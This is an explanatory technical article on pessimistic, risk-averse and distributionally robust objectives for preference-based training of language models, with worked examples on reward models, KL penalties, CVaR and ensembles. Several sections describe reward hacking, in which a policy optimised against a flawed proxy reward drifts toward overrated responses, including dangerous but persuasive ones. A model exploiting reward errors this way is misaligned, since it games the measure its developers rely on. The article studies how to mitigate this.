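# Pessimistic and distributionally robust objectives in preference-based alignment

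## How models are trained on preferences and how the learned reward fails

Pessimistic and distributionally robust objectives are used to train a language model on human preferences while allowing for possible errors in the preference data or in the score learned from it. In ordinary preference training, a developer uses people's choices between pairs of answers to learn a numerical score, then adjusts the model until its answers score highly. The score is an estimate of what people want, and strong optimisation tends to find answers whose scores are too high. Pessimistic methods lower the score when there is little evidence for it. Distributionally robust methods pick the model that does best in the worst case across a range of plausible scores or datasets.

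### From comparisons to a reward

A language model takes a prompt x, such as a question, and produces a response y. It samples each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so one prompt can lead to many responses. The model thus assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response. π is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Preference training usually starts from a policy that can already follow instructions because developers have fine-tuned it on answers that people wrote. This starting point is called the reference policy, π_ref.

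Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* why annotators are asked to compare responses instead of writing more example answers. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer, and people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. In their running example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position might have changed since its last update. The annotator preferred the second answer. A preference dataset contains many such records, each with a prompt, a winner y_w and a loser y_l.

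The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality q(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal quality, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that is better by one unit has a 73% chance, and one that is better by two units has an 88% chance. The model therefore allows for annotators who sometimes choose the worse response. As Liu and colleagues stress, comparisons can reveal only differences in quality, because adding 10 to every response's quality would change none of the probabilities.

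The developer then trains a reward model, typically a language model whose final layer now outputs a single number r(x, y). The model is trained by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the preferred response y_w scores one unit higher than y_l, and 1.31 if it scores one unit lower. The resulting r is the proxy reward. It is fitted only to the responses in the dataset, so its scores for other responses are extrapolations.

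### Optimising the reward

Simply maximising the proxy reward would let the policy wander anywhere. The standard objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with the rest of this pipeline, therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average E runs over prompts and over responses from π. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt,

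KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

with the sum over all responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and becomes large when π often gives responses that π_ref almost never gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The KL coefficient β sets the price.

This objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and the proxy reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 1, B's weight is 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 against 0.9 for A, so B's probability rises to 23%. At β = 0.25, B's weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.5, and its probability rises to 86%. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 increases the KL divergence from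 the reference policy from 0.07 to 1.58 nats.

That is a success if B is the better answer. But if the reward model is wrong about B and its true quality is −1, average true quality falls from −0.1 under the reference policy to −0.86 at β = 0.25, while the average proxy reward rises from 0.1 to 0.86. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three responses, in which the worst response has the highest proxy reward but a reference probability of only 2%. Because that response is so rare, the proxy still correlates with quality across ordinary samples from the reference policy, and a developer who checked the reward model on those samples would be reassured.

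No one can add up the formula over every possible text, so developers approximate it in several ways.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy itself. The conventional formula for the KL divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

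Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy itself. The developer samples responses from the current policy and scores each with the proxy reward minus the KL penalty. Subtracting the score predicted by a second network, the value function, gives the advantage, and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. To keep each update small, PPO clips the objective so that it gives no incentive to push the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow range, from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, calls this clipped objective "pessimistic". This pessimism concerns the size of an update and does not protect against a wrong reward.

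*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt. In the version described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of this division, rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2 and 3, so when responses are nearly equal in quality, small errors in the proxy reward can determine the direction of the update.

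Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling constant. It is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt. So Z(x) cancels, and the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy:

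−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

The developer minimises this loss over the stored comparisons, without sampling during training. The loss is a rewritten form of the same objective and still contains a reward, the log-ratio between the policy and its reference. This reward can be wrong for the same reasons as before.

### Over-optimisation

The classic measurement of how a learned reward fails dates from the GPT-3 era. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout optimisation. This would have taken an impractical number of human labels, so they replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), whose score, the gold reward, stood in for true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response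 with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-N, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept going up. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. This is over-optimisation, or reward hacking. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold score's gain:

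best-of-N: d(a − b d)

PPO: d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, beyond which the optimised policy is worse than the starting policy. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to N = 1,000, then tested its prediction at N = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more; the gold score peaked at almost the same KL with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. In PPO, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the policy at some point on the same curve of gold score against KL without improving the curve, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this finding was sensitive to training settings.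 They also noted that a gold model leaves out one source of error, the mismatch between what annotators choose and what people actually want.

The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical questions. Their proxy was GPT-4o mini, a cheap language model that marked each response against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark responses to a separate set of medical prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score on the same responses climbed to 72%. On science questions the stronger judge's score fell more steeply, dropping 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Yang and colleagues argue that a harsher gold judge could not by itself produce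 this decline, since a constant bias would shift its scores by the same amount throughout training. Because their proxy was a judge with a checklist rather than a reward model fitted to comparisons, the experiment extends Gao's finding more than it replicates it.

DPO also suffers from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that Gao's curve for PPO also describes DPO-type methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold reward. The curve fits with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

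How far can a policy safely go, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, where true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, no method can gain more than

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further divergence buys nothing that the data can support. They then repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold gain grew very nearly in line with √(log M). That is slow: 500 times as much data raises √(log M) by about 40%. For the smallest proxy the experiment could not tell √(log M) apart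 from plain log M, but either way, collecting more comparisons pushes the peak up only gradually.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy need not make the gold reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example like that of a reward model that scores every response exactly 5 points too high. It still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-N under it does no harm. Random noise need not cause a decline either. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy, but more slowly. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy. For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must depend on which responses the policy moves toward. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the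 fall to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

### Acting on a low estimate

The highest-scoring response's score tends to overstate its quality, even when scores are right on average, because picking the maximum favors responses with large positive errors. If ten responses all have a true quality of 0 and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the highest score will average 1.54. With 100 responses it will average 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2, though the chosen response is no better than the others.

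The problem gets worse when some scores rest on less evidence than others. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) analyse this for offline reinforcement learning, where a system must learn from a fixed record of past actions, such as hospital files, and cannot try new ones. In their simplest case, each action's estimated value is the average of its recorded rewards, and the standard error of that average shrinks with the square root of the number of records of that action.

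Suppose one action has a true value of 0.5 and 100 records, so the standard error of its average is 0.1. Twenty others have a true value of 0 and a single record each, with a standard error of 1. Choosing the action with the highest average picks a worse action about 999 times in 1,000, because at least one of the twenty will almost certainly score higher than the best action by chance. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. The choice depends on the same data that produced the errors, so it tends to favour actions whose values are overestimated.

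Their remedy is to subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate and choose the action with the highest result. The result is a lower confidence bound, and this literature calls acting on it pessimism. The method chooses the well-documented action in the example about 80% of the time with a margin of two standard errors, and nearly 99% of the time with a margin of three.

The guarantee takes one line. Write r for the estimate, q for the true value and Γ for the margin, and suppose Γ is wide enough that every estimate lies within its margin of the truth. Then

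q(chosen) ≥ r(chosen) − Γ(chosen) ≥ r(best) − Γ(best) ≥ q(best) − 2Γ(best).

The first and last steps use the width of the margin, and the middle step holds because the chosen action has the highest lower bound. So regret, the gap between the best action's reward and the chosen action's reward, is at most twice the uncertainty about the best action. Uncertainty about the other actions doesn't affect this bound, however large it is. Jin and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for problems that involve a sequence of decisions.

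The bound can also exclude the best action. If one of the twenty poorly documented actions were actually the best, with a value of 1, it would be selected under the three-error margin only about one time in seventy. Pessimism works well when the data include plenty of good behaviour, and badly when hardly anyone has tried the best option.

Preference training has much the same problem. The comparisons are fixed, and although fresh labels on the policy's new responses would correct many errors, they are expensive. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the argument to preference training in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses that a policy favours. A pessimistic method needs data that cover only the good policy it is meant to match, whereas other methods generally need data that cover every policy they might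 end up with. The KL penalty in the standard objective is already a rough form of caution, but Huang and colleagues prove it too weak to prevent over-optimisation. In the example, the margin Γ was easy to calculate from the number of records per action. Almost every response a language model writes is new, so developers have to estimate Γ another way, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models. Huang and colleagues consider estimating it efficiently to be perhaps the greatest obstacle to pessimism in language models.

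## Deciding which kind of error or failure to guard against

Papers on preference training use the words "pessimistic", "robust" and "risk-averse" for methods that address three different problems. The reward model may be wrong about a response (reward error). Subtracting a margin from the reward guards against this when the score rests on too little evidence. The prompts, annotators or labels in the training data may differ from those at deployment (data shift). The policy may also give mostly good responses and a few very bad ones (a bad tail), even when the reward is exactly right. A developer has to decide which problem matters most, because a method that fixes one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

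### Reward error, data shift and bad tails

Reward error arises easily, even when training data and settings are held fixed. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, then used them to score the same responses on a scale of 1 to 20. For preferred answers to safety prompts, the median variance of the ten scores was 5.14, a standard deviation of more than two points. Part of this spread may be a harmless constant offset between models, but the models also differed on the gap between the preferred and the rejected response. The variance of that gap averaged 2.37 on ordinary chat prompts and only 0.09 on reasoning prompts, so some scores deserve much more trust than others.

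With data shift, the developer is unsure which cases will come up and who will judge them. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) addresses users who bring tasks that are rare in the preference data, and preferences that drift over time. Other work in this group assumes that annotators flipped some fraction of the labels, or that someone tampered with them. Data shift often causes reward error, because reward models tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. But a developer could have a perfect reward model and still train the policy on the wrong mix of prompts.

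Even when the scores and data are perfect, a model can still produce rare, very harmful responses. Safety training often limits the average harmfulness of responses, and Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe responses can then offset toxic ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem with rare catastrophes in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* and propose comparing whole distributions of harm instead of averages.

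Economists make a related distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and ambiguity, where they are partly unknown. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces this distinction back to at least 1921. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on an urn with an unknown mix, even if the unknown mix might offer better odds. A bad tail is a matter of risk, because the developer can sample from the policy as often as needed to learn how common bad responses are. Reward error and data shift are closer to ambiguity, because sampling more responses does not reveal what people want or what next year's users will ask.

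The meaning of "risk" varies in this literature. Banerjee and colleagues use it for the probability that training produces a policy no better than the reference policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses much the same definition, but lists as a limitation that measures of the tail or of worst-case regret may capture other aspects of robustness.

### One template with different contents

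Most of these methods fit one template:

maximise over policies π the minimum over u in U of J(π, u).

J(π, u) is the policy's average reward in the situation u, usually minus the KL penalty. U is the ambiguity set, the collection of situations that the developer treats as possible. One can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst u in the set. Leaving out the KL penalty, the template takes these forms:

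Reward error: max over π, min over r′ in R, of E[r′(x, y)], with x from D and y from π.

Data shift: max over π, min over D′ within distance δ of D, of E[r(x, y)], with x from D′ and y from π.

Bad tail: max over π, min over weights w, of E[w(x, y) r(x, y)], with x from D and y from π.

For reward error, the set R contains reward functions that are consistent with the evidence. The margin method is the special case in which R contains every reward function within Γ(x, y) of the estimate r(x, y). The adversary then lowers the reward for every response to r(x, y) − Γ(x, y), and the policy maximises the average of this lowered reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer adversary, which is penalised for departing from the developer's beliefs about the reward. Other methods minimise the worst-case regret instead of maximising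 the worst-case value.

For data shift, D is the distribution of prompts in training, and the set contains distributions close to it. Mandal and colleagues mainly measure distance by total variation, so δ = 0.1 lets the adversary replace up to 10% of the prompts. They use the same idea when fitting the reward model, but hold the learned reward fixed when training the policy.

When the goal is to guard against a bad tail of outcomes, the adversary can only give some of the policy's own outcomes more weight than others. It cannot change the reward or the prompts themselves. The limits on the weights w come from a risk measure called conditional value at risk.

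In each case the size of the set matters as much as its contents. Shrinking it to a single point gives ordinary training. A very large set makes the policy cautious about situations that the evidence already rules out. Kuhn and colleagues describe this as a weakness of the early sets, which described distributions only by features such as their mean and variance.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Let Z be the reward of a randomly drawn outcome. The α-quantile of Z is the score that marks off the worst α fraction of outcomes. Finance calls this the value at risk:

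VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α}.

VaR tells a developer where the tail begins but not how bad it gets. Conditional value at risk, CVaR, averages over the tail. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the average of all the quantiles up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(Z) dγ.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome. Papers that work with costs instead of rewards use the upper tail, so their signs are reversed.

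Suppose policy P scores 8 in 95% of cases and −20 in the other 5%, while policy Q always scores 6. P has the higher mean, at 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.6. The worst 5% of P's outcomes all score −20. The worst 10% average −6, because half score −20 and half score 8.

| Measure | P | Q | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.6 | 6 | P |
| CVaR at 10% | −6 | 6 | Q |
| CVaR at 5% | −20 | 6 | Q |
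| VaR at 10% | 8 | 6 | P |
| VaR at 5% | −20 | 6 | Q |

For any α of at least 5%, P's CVaR is 8 − 1.4/α. This equals Q's score of 6 at α = 70%, so a developer prefers P only when averaging over more than the worst 70% of outcomes. VaR behaves worse, because at 10% it favours P and would still favour P if the bad outcomes scored −2,000.

Papers often give a simpler formula for CVaR, the mean of all outcomes at or below VaR. For P at 10% this gives the wrong answer. VaR is 8, every outcome is at or below 8, and the formula returns the plain mean of 6.6. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, state the condition under which the simple formula holds, which is that no lump of probability sits exactly at VaR. Pass/fail marks and ten-point ratings break this condition all the time. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large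 Language Models*, give the simple formula as their definition but train with another expression:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − Z, 0)] / α }.

This formula stays correct when probability is concentrated on single values. For P at the 10% level, the best η is 8, which gives 8 − (0.05 × 28)/0.1 = −6.

### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR can also be written as a minimum over weights, which is what puts it in the template:

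CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of E[w Z], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still sum to one. To lower the expected score as much as possible, the adversary raises the probability of the worst outcome as far as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the total reaches one. This happens once the raised outcomes include the worst α fraction, because α × 1/α = 1. All other outcomes then have probability zero, so the expected score is the average score over that worst fraction.

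For P at α = 10%, the cap is 10, so the adversary can raise the probability of −20 from 5% to 50%. The other 50% stays on 8, and the expected score is −10 + 4 = −6. At α = 5%, the cap is 20, the bad outcome becomes certain, and the score is −20. The adversary cannot change Q's score at either level, because all of Q's outcomes are the same.

A developer who optimises CVaR is therefore doing distributionally robust optimisation, with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely as before. Chow and colleagues extend this to sequences of decisions, where the limit applies to the product of the adversary's changes across all steps. If the limit is 10, an adversary who doubles the probability of a bad event at one step has a factor of 5 left for all the other steps combined. CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, a family that satisfies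 a few consistency rules. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019), each of these measures corresponds to an ambiguity set, and any convex and compact ambiguity set yields such a measure.

The CVaR formula does not specify which outcomes the adversary can reweight. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses CVaR to reweight training examples, which guards against data shift. Chaudhary and colleagues rank all the responses in a batch together, regardless of prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues instead take the CVaR of the responses to each prompt, then average over prompts.

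These choices can give very different numbers. Suppose P always scores −20 on questions about drug doses, which make up 5% of prompts, and 8 on everything else. Pooling all responses gives a CVaR at 5% of −20. Computing CVaR for each prompt and then averaging gives 6.6, the same as the plain mean, because P's scores don't vary within any prompt.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) treats preference training as a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred response. It separates four sources of variation to which a risk measure can be applied: the prompts, the sampled responses, the annotator groups and the opponent's responses. Applying the measure to annotator groups or the opponent's responses changes the policy that the paper's training method aims for. Applying it to prompts or sampled responses changes only the course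 of training, because the method's ideal solution already brings the loss to zero on every prompt, and reweighting zeros has no effect. A developer who applies a risk measure only to prompts or sampled responses could therefore end up with the same policy as without it.

### Telling the problems apart

A developer can look for reward error by scoring the same responses with several separately trained reward models and comparing the models' score gaps between responses, as Banerjee and colleagues did. Wide disagreement is good evidence that some of the models are wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right because, as Hahami and colleagues note, models in an ensemble can share the same failures.

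*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement among annotators separately from disagreement among models, using the spread of several people's ratings and the spread of several models' estimates. More data should shrink the spread among models, but it will not make people agree if they want different things. In that case, the developer has to ask whose preferences the deployed model will serve.

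Evaluations for data shift should report results by group, such as topic, language or type of annotator. One of the standard reward models that Mandal and colleagues trained averaged 72.3% accuracy on a benchmark, but it picked the better response 96.5% of the time on ordinary chat prompts and 45% of the time on hard ones, which is worse than chance. A low score for one group may mean that the training data had too few such prompts, or that the group is harder. If adding such examples to the training data raises the score, poor representation was at least part of the problem.

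To check for a bad tail, the developer samples many responses to one prompt and looks at the lowest scores. If 5% of responses to a prompt are terrible, ten samples will include at least one only 40% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing one takes 59 samples. The scores should come from a judge that the developer trusts more than the training reward. Liu, Wu and colleagues suggest having people rate a set of responses to each prompt and averaging the worst ratings, though they leave this to future work.

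In the drug-dose example, repeated sampling on one prompt would miss the problem because P scores the same every time. Grouping scores by topic would reveal it. If the bad responses were instead spread evenly over all prompts, every topic would average 6.6 and only repeated sampling would find them.

### Why one remedy may not help with another problem

In the same example, if dose questions rise from 5% to 10% of prompts, P's mean falls to 5.2, below Q's 6, so a method that guards against a shift of this size in the prompts would choose Q. If the bad responses are instead spread evenly, P's mean stays at 6.6 whatever the mix of prompts, and the same method would choose P. Pessimism about the reward does not help either when the reward model is certain and correct about every response, because the margin is then zero and P still has the higher mean.

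CVaR can do harm when the reward is wrong. Suppose P's bad responses are dangerous but persuasive, and the reward model scores them 9 instead of −20. By the proxy reward, the worst 5% of P's responses are then ordinary ones that score 8, so P's CVaR at 5% is 8, which beats Q's. A policy that always gave the dangerous response would have a CVaR of 9, higher than either. Risk-averse training would therefore push the policy away from ordinary responses and towards the dangerous ones it was supposed to prevent.

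Reweighting prompts has a similar weakness, because it uses the learned reward to identify the prompts on which the policy does badly. Mandal and colleagues find the worst case by reweighting the examples in each training batch, so a kind of prompt that never appears in the data gets no weight, however large δ is. The remedies for the other two problems rely on the learned reward to find what needs fixing, which suggests dealing with reward error first.

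A developer can also guard against more than one problem. Rigter and colleagues study uncertainty about how an environment works together with chance events within it. For a driverless taxi, these could be the day's traffic conditions and the timing of the lights. The researchers apply CVaR to both together, so the adversary has a single budget to divide between them. At α = 5%, the adversary can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely overall, for example by making a bad version of the environment 4 times as likely and bad luck within it 5 times as likely.

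The same construction could cover both uncertainty about the reward and the low-reward tail of the policy's own responses, by sampling a plausible reward function and then a response. The adversary could still choose only among rewards that the developer had thought possible, so if every reward model gives a dangerous response a 9, its worst-case score is also 9.

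## Estimating reward uncertainty and lowering the reward

To subtract a margin from a reward, a developer needs an estimate of how wrong the reward might be for each response. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide one, because it can give the same score to a response similar to thousands in its training data and a response unlike any of them. Developers get the estimate by comparing several reward models or by training one model that outputs a range. They then have to turn the range into a single effective reward for the policy to maximise.

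### Where the estimate comes from

The most direct way to estimate reward uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores for the same response differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models on identical data and changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Each added model increases the compute required, since it needs its own training run and has to score every response during policy training. Larger ensembles also need more storage, which Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, put at about 90 GB for ten reward models of 2 billion parameters, compared with 9.34 GB for one.

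They avoided most of that computation by sharing the model. They trained one reward model part of the way, attached nine more output layers, or heads, and then trained only the heads. The ten heads have 20,480 parameters between them, and a single pass through the model gives ten scores. But every head uses the same 2,048 features, so if the features don't capture something about a response, none of the ten scores can reflect it. With fixed features the training loss is also convex, so heads trained for long enough on the same data should all settle on the same weights. Part of their disagreement therefore reflects when training stopped rather than how much evidence there was.

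*RewardUQ* (2026) describes an intermediate option in which each member of the ensemble has its own low-rank adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights spread through the layers of the shared model. Adapters can change the features as well as the final layer, but each one needs its own pass through the model. The paper also describes dropout, which randomly switches off units just before the output. Repeating this many times gives a spread of rewards from a single trained model.

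A Bayesian last layer replaces the handful of heads with a probability distribution over all possible heads. Let φ be the vector of features for a response, and suppose that, given the comparisons, the head's weights have mean m and covariance matrix S. The reward then has mean mᵀφ and variance φᵀSφ. The variance is large when φ points in a direction along which the compared responses hardly differed, because the comparisons provide little information about that direction. Hahami and colleagues estimate that the method takes one pass plus one matrix-vector product. With 2,048 features, S has about 4.2 million entries, which is few compared with the number of parameters in the reward model. But the method treats the features as fixed, so a bad response whose features resemble those of good ones gets a high mean reward with low variance.

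Quantile regression trains one model to output several points of the reward distribution, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. For the quantile at level τ, the training loss is τ per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ per unit when it is too high. At τ = 0.1, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is the value that only 10% of ratings fall below. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) uses this to learn a whole reward distribution, which may have several peaks, and trains the policy on its lower quantiles. Running the model takes about as much compute as running an ordinary reward model. However, the spread mostly reflects how much ratings of similar responses vary, so a response that divides annotators gets a wide range even if the data contain thousands like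 it, and a response unlike any in the data can get a narrow one.

### Combining several scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning an ensemble's scores r₁, …, r_k into one reward:

Mean: the average of the scores, μ.

Minimum: the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation.

Variance penalty: μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

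The mean is not pessimistic, because one model that greatly overrates a response can still pull the average up. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. But if one model scores a good response too low, the minimum is too low as well. The variance penalty lies between the two, but the right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same ranking.

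Suppose three reward models score three responses to one prompt:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9, 8, −2 | 5 | −2 | 2.53 |
| C | 6, 5, 3 | 4.67 | 3 | 4.51 |

Taking the mean selects B, although the third model gives it a very low score. Taking the minimum selects A, and applying the variance penalty selects C. The scores alone don't show which choice is right, because B may be an excellent answer that the third model scored too low.

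The minimum and the variance penalty make sense only if the models share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not ensure. If the third model added 10 to all its scores here, the scores would become 4, 4, 14 for A, 9, 8, 8 for B and 6, 5, 13 for C. The minimum and the variance penalty would now both pick B, while the mean would rank the responses as before. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Developers could also subtract each model's score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt.

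### An adversary who pays to shift the reward

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules come from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response, for example probability one third on each of the three models' scores. An adversary can replace p with another distribution Q in order to lower the average reward, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

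r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, write C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define a tilted distribution Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C, which gives low rewards more weight. Putting these into the definition of KL and rearranging gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) = β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the adversary's best choice is Q*, and

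r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

In finance, this is called the entropic risk measure. For response B at β = 1, the adversary puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the score of −2 and incurs a penalty of about 1.10, which gives an effective reward of −0.90. At β = 5, the penalty for shifting weight is higher, so the adversary puts only 80% on −2. This lowers the average to 0.06, and adding the penalty of 2.33 gives an effective reward of 2.39.

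When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from moving, and r̃ is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can move with almost no penalty, and r̃ is the minimum. Between these extremes, r̃ changes smoothly from one to the other. In the example, A has the highest r̃ when β is below about 1.1, C when β is between about 1.1 and 36, and B when β is above about 36.

The variance penalty appears if p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and taking the logarithm leaves

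r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation, which is most accurate when β is large. The next term in the series depends on the distribution's skew, and lowers the reward further if the long tail is on the low side.

At small β the approximation can be badly wrong. For B at β = 1, the normal rule gives 5 − 24.7/2 ≈ −7.3. That calculation divides by k to estimate the variance, as Coste and colleagues do. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1, which would give −13.5. Both results are far below B's lowest score of −2, and no weighted average of 9, 8 and −2 can be lower than −2. One could defend a result below −2 by saying that the three models are only a sample and that a fourth might have given B a −10, but that defense relies on an assumed shape for a tail that nobody has observed.

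Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal rule as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of a distribution. The variance estimate is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value for five models. A cautious developer could compute both versions and treat a normal-rule reward below the lowest score as a sign that β is too small for the approximation.

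So far β has been the coefficient of the penalty on the adversary, not the KL coefficient of the standard training objective. Hahami and colleagues use one number for both, which they present as a simplification. The two coefficients penalize different things, and a developer can set the adversary's to cβ for any positive c. Using one number removes a setting and means that a policy allowed to move further also faces a stronger uncertainty penalty. But the resulting λ can be far from what has worked in practice. In some of their PPO runs, Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of β = 0.01 with λ = 0.1. Using the same β for both would have required λ = 50, 500 times as large.

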